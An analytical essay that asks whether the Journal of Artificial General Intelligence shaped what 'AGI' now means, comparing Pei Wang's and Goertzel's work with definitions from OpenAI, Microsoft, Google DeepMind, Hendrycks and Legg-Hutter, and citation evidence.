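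With 531 citations, Wang's article would rank in about the top 6% of everything AIJ has published, since AIJ's h-index of 299 means that fewer than 300 of its 4,829 works have 300 citations or more. JAGI is marginal as a place to publish, but at least one of its articles has been cited as much as a leading paper in a leading journal. This may be partly due to the format, as JAGI followed the article in 2020 with a special issue of commentaries by other researchers, which had 25 contributors and ran to 100 pages. dblp records the commentaries as a single item, and organising a debate of that kind adds almost nothing to a journal's score.

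## Whether the journal shaped what AGI now means

The main evidence that JAGI influenced the meaning of "AGI" is Wang's heavily cited *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which prompted the issue of commentaries, and Ben Goertzel's 2014 survey of the field. Both had readers outside the AGI community, but the way most people now use the term comes more from the frontier labs than from either author.

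### Wang's definition of intelligence

Wang holds that a definition of AI sets the goal of research, so groups with different definitions will build different systems and accept different results as progress. He gave four criteria for a good working definition: it should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. These criteria can conflict. For example, defining intelligence as a certain score on a certain test would draw a very sharp boundary, but researchers might then build systems that can do little except pass the test.

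Wang sorted existing definitions by the aspect of human intelligence that researchers want to reproduce: the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, the capability to solve practical problems, a set of cognitive functions, or a general principle of rationality. He still uses these five headings in his online introduction to AGI, where he puts ChatGPT under behaviour, the Go-playing program AlphaGo under capability, and his own project, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), under principle.

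He himself defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" means that the system has limited processing power, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and that nothing restricts what those tasks are about. By this standard, a program that sorts lists perfectly is not intelligent, because its designer supplied everything it needs and it learns nothing from the lists it sorts. A program that plays chess badly but improves with experience, under fixed limits of time and memory, has some intelligence. A system's current performance therefore matters less than its ability to learn to handle what it was not prepared for.

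### The 2020 commentaries

*Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) collected the responses to Wang's article. The contributors included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; François Chollet, then at Google; and John Laird, one of the creators of Soar. The issue is the best evidence that JAGI could get the attention of leading mainstream AI researchers, and it appeared more than two years before ChatGPT.

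Most of the contributors discussed here did not adopt Wang's definition. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, accepted it as "a" definition but not as "the" definition. He prefers a "big tent" in which researchers with different definitions work side by side. Applying one of Wang's own criteria, he argued that the definition is not exact enough to stand alone, because the meaning of "insufficient knowledge and resources" becomes clear only after about two and a half pages of explanation. Stone also rejected the need for a separate term such as "AGI", arguing that the field of AI already has room for both narrow and broad research. JAGI published this argument against the label in its own title, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that the journal is closed to critics.

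Sutton defended an older definition in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020). McCarthy had called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton argued that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone who uses a thermostat may find it helpful to think of it as trying to keep the room warm, while a technician repairing it will think about its parts. On this view, a system has goals to the extent that people understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. Intelligence is then a matter of results, whereas Wang defines it by the conditions under which a system works and adapts.

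Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin took a middle position in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, their reply to Wang. They thought he had captured many components of intelligence but should have given slightly more weight to success at tasks, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport raised a more basic objection in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020), that Wang had promised to define a field of research but had defined only "intelligence".

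Wang responded to the commentaries in the same issue, and his broader position partly answers Stone. In a technical report with the same title as the article, Wang granted that rival definitions each have theoretical and practical value, but he called some of them incompatible. A researcher can therefore tolerate many definitions in the field and still have to choose one for a particular project. In 2026, Wang similarly wrote that the different interpretations of AGI could not replace one another. This is closer to Stone's big tent than the original article seemed to be, though Wang still thinks the different definitions need clearer labels.

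The commentaries show that the article started a serious debate, but they don't establish that it changed what people mean by AGI. Stone, Sutton and Rapaport each offered or defended a different definition. Wang's article defines "artificial intelligence", which he uses in what he regards as its original sense. Many who cite it may just need a definition of AI for a paper on law, business or education, so its large citation count is poor evidence that it influenced the term "AGI".

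### Goertzel's survey

Goertzel's *Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects* (2014) covers definitions, designs and tests of AGI in 48 pages. He reviewed definitions from mathematics, engineering and biology. He divided designs into symbolic systems, "emergentist" systems, where intelligence is meant to arise from many simple interacting parts, hybrids of the two, and "universalist" systems, which start from a mathematical ideal of a perfect agent. He concluded that it might be fairly easy to recognise a finished human-level system, such as a robot that could graduate from school or university, but that measuring partial progress was much more controversial. Several of the best-known recent papers on AGI address the problem of measuring partial progress.

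The survey also reached Japan through a mainstream organisation. In May 2014, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence ran a special issue introducing AGI in its magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 3*, with an article by Goertzel under the same title as the survey. Based on its page numbers, the article was at most six pages long, so it was probably a condensed version. JAGI did not formally publish the full survey until 30 December, nine months after accepting it, which makes it difficult to credit the journal with introducing the subject in Japan.

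Authors still use Goertzel's survey as a standard reference. *The Start Button Problem* (2025), a paper on human responsibility for AI, includes two of his formulations in a table of definitions. One describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals in a variety of contexts, and the other adds that the system should handle situations quite unlike those its creators anticipated. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind AGI, cites Goertzel for the widespread emphasis on "generality, adaptability and flexibility". These authors do not belong to the project Goertzel was promoting, so his survey has some reach beyond it.

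Michael Timothy Bennett's more recent overview, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), draws on both JAGI articles. He cites Goertzel and prefers Wang's idea of adaptation with limited resources to several better-known definitions. He then makes Wang's idea more formal by defining one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. He counts a system as an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Bennett is clearly building on a definition from JAGI, but he also gives a good deal of space to NARS, Goertzel's Hyperon and AERA, a self-programming system from Kristinn Thórisson's group. His paper is therefore mainly evidence that the journal matters to people who already follow the AGI community's work.

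### How the frontier labs came to define the term

The labs were using the term well before the public noticed it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is based on results, regardless of how a system learns or how much data it needs. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers tried to assess in several papers how close the new language models were to AGI, and most of those papers also started from what the models could do.

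In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They tested the model on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the Microsoft paper explicitly claimed that large language models have a form of general intelligence. In his introduction to the field, Wang lists it among the papers that represent ChatGPT, though he attributes its claim to "some people".

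Later that year Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which ICML published in 2024. Their scheme rates systems on what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise as depth and breadth, meaning how well a system does tasks compared with people and how wide a range of tasks it does to that standard. A "competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and AGIs at higher levels would outperform larger shares of skilled adults. They placed ChatGPT at the "emerging" level, one step below competent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judged systems by their capabilities rather than the processes behind them, and did not require AGI to be conscious or deployed in the real world.

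*Levels of AGI* retains part of the older idea that intelligence is the ability to learn, because it requires general systems to be able to learn new skills. Google DeepMind researchers extended the scheme in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) by adding a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. This makes the comparison with people more detailed without changing its basis.

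In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues went further towards measuring progress to AGI with a single number. They required an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both its range of mental abilities and its level of skill. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from the results of many mental tests, and gave each equal weight in a total score, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. This is the kind of measure of partial progress that Goertzel had found so controversial in 2014.

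By February 2026, some academics thought AGI had been achieved. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current language models have general intelligence, starting from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where all four authors have worked, described their three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation and basic literacy, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the best models had passed the first two tiers and that the third goes beyond what general intelligence requires, since very few humans meet it.

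The commentary directly conflicts with Wang's conception of intelligence over the importance of learning efficiency. Critics note that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues replied, in a passage that readers quoted on the philosophy site Daily Nous, that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This is a strong reply if intelligence is defined as skill. But under Wang's definition, adaptation with limited knowledge and resources, the faster learner is more intelligent, so the example supports the critics. Chen and colleagues could hardly have treated efficiency as a side issue if this definition, JAGI's best known, had become the standard one.

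### JAGI articles in the labs' references

A citation would be the most direct sign that these later definitions drew on the journal. At least one of the four main texts cites it. Bubeck and colleagues refer readers to Goertzel's survey when they mention that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" became popular in the early 2000s. However, they took their working definition from a statement on intelligence that 52 psychologists signed in 1994.

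Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and case studies. *Defining AI Agents* names eight sources for these, including Alan Turing, the philosopher John Searle, Legg and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman. None of the eight is a JAGI article. It was not possible to count all the JAGI articles in any of the four reference lists.

| Text | Basis of its account of AGI | JAGI articles cited |
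|---|---|---|
| *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) | Broad abilities at or above human level | At least 1 (Goertzel's survey) |
| *Levels of AGI* (2023, ICML 2024) | Performance and range of tasks, compared with skilled adults | 0 of the 8 named sources for earlier definitions; full count not established |
| *A Definition of AGI* (2025) | Abilities of a well-educated adult, from a psychological theory | Not established |
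| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Almost all human cognitive tasks | Not established |

The citation in *Sparks*, one of the most widely discussed AI papers of 2023, is more than a journal of JAGI's size could have expected. But *Sparks* credits Goertzel with documenting the term's history, and its conclusions would be the same without the citation. A fuller count might find a few more citations of this kind. They would change the overall picture only if one of the later definitions depended on an argument first made in JAGI.

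### What the AGI community published elsewhere

Some of the ideas behind the current use of "AGI" came from people close to the journal, but they reached the public by other routes. The phrase itself came into use before JAGI existed. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in a paper on nanotechnology and security. According to an account quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence*, Legg later suggested it independently to Goertzel, who adopted it with Cassio Pennachin as the title of their book. Legg then helped to found DeepMind and co-wrote *Levels of AGI*. His career connects the early AGI community to a frontier lab more directly than any article in the journal does.

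Legg and Hutter also wrote the community's most influential formal definition, which appeared in 2007 in the journal *Minds and Machines*. After reviewing some 70 existing definitions, they described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that can simulate the environment, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. An agent scores high if it does well in many environments, especially simple ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Another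 problem, which Bennett mentions, is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and with a suitable choice of language almost any agent can come out as the best.

This definition has more clearly influenced later work than Wang's. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the ARC puzzles, takes Legg and Hutter's summary as a starting point but shifts the emphasis to how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a Daily Nous discussion of the *Nature* commentary, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran named Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper as the best case he knew for a universal idea of intelligence. JAGI gave specialists a place to refine the definition after it was already well known. Hibbard's paper in the first issue dealt with bias in formal measures of this type, and he returned to the subject with Samuel Alexander in 2021, according to researchr.

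The community's main attempt to agree on a research plan also appeared outside JAGI, in AAAI's *AI Magazine*. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012) presented the results of a workshop held in Tennessee in October 2009. Its 12 authors, who included Goertzel, aimed for systems with the broad range of general intelligence found in humans, and arranged seven test scenarios along a path that followed human development from infancy to adulthood. They also listed requirements for an AGI's design, the first being that the system should not need reprogramming for each new task. They adapted these from a paper that Laird and Robert Wray had given at the AGI conference, so the requirements reached a mainstream AI magazine without first appearing in JAGI. The Japanese special issue of 2014 translated the roadmap too, and gave it considerably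 more space than Goertzel's survey.

The roadmap contains an early version of the economic definition that OpenAI made famous. Adams and colleagues quoted Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, who had written in *AI Magazine* in 2005 that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks that people do for pay. Goertzel, in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), calls this the pragmatic approach, one of five ways of thinking about general intelligence. The resemblance alone doesn't establish that the idea passed from Nilsson through the roadmap to OpenAI's charter. Several people could have had such a simple idea independently, and its best-known early statement came from a mainstream researcher in a mainstream magazine.

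The same caution applies to the use of psychology. Wang writes that the concept of AGI was inspired by psychologists' "general intelligence", or *g*, a factor meant to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Adams and colleagues discussed *g* and its critics at length, and Hendrycks and colleagues later based their score on a theory from the same tradition, but both groups could have drawn directly on psychology rather than on the journal.

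### Whether the journal gained from the attention

JAGI's output fell during the years when public interest in AGI grew fastest. If the labs had made AGI a respectable subject partly by drawing on the journal's work, one might expect some of the new interest to have reached the journal. The fall in output does not rule this out, because submissions could have risen without leading to more articles if most were poor or the editors had too little time to handle them. Submission counts would be the best measure, but JAGI does not appear to publish them, and there is no reliable year-by-year citation count for the whole journal that would show a change after 2022.

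None of the JAGI titles that researchr lists from 2021 to 2025 mentions language models. One article from March 2023, Shreya Rajagopal's *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*, draws on research into how animals learn. It responds to *Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 paper in which Sutton and colleagues at the frontier lab DeepMind argued that maximising reward could be sufficient to produce general intelligence. They published that paper in AIJ, a mainstream journal.

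The editors do not seem to have claimed any benefit from the boom either. The aims on the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence website still describe AGI as a young field outside the AI mainstream. In the February 2026 version of his introduction, Wang writes that, under the influence of the media and large companies, many people treat "AGI" and language models as the same thing and are unaware of other interpretations. He cites the contents of the journal and the AGI conferences as proof that the two are different.

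He also concedes that the interpretation behind many current debates, an AI that can solve every problem humans can solve, is "intuitive and widely accepted". Critics find his own version, a system that can try to solve any problem it can represent, vague and unlike anything human. As the journal's editor, Wang has good reason to emphasise its influence, so his statement that the public learned the term elsewhere is fairly strong evidence that JAGI did not set the term's present meaning.
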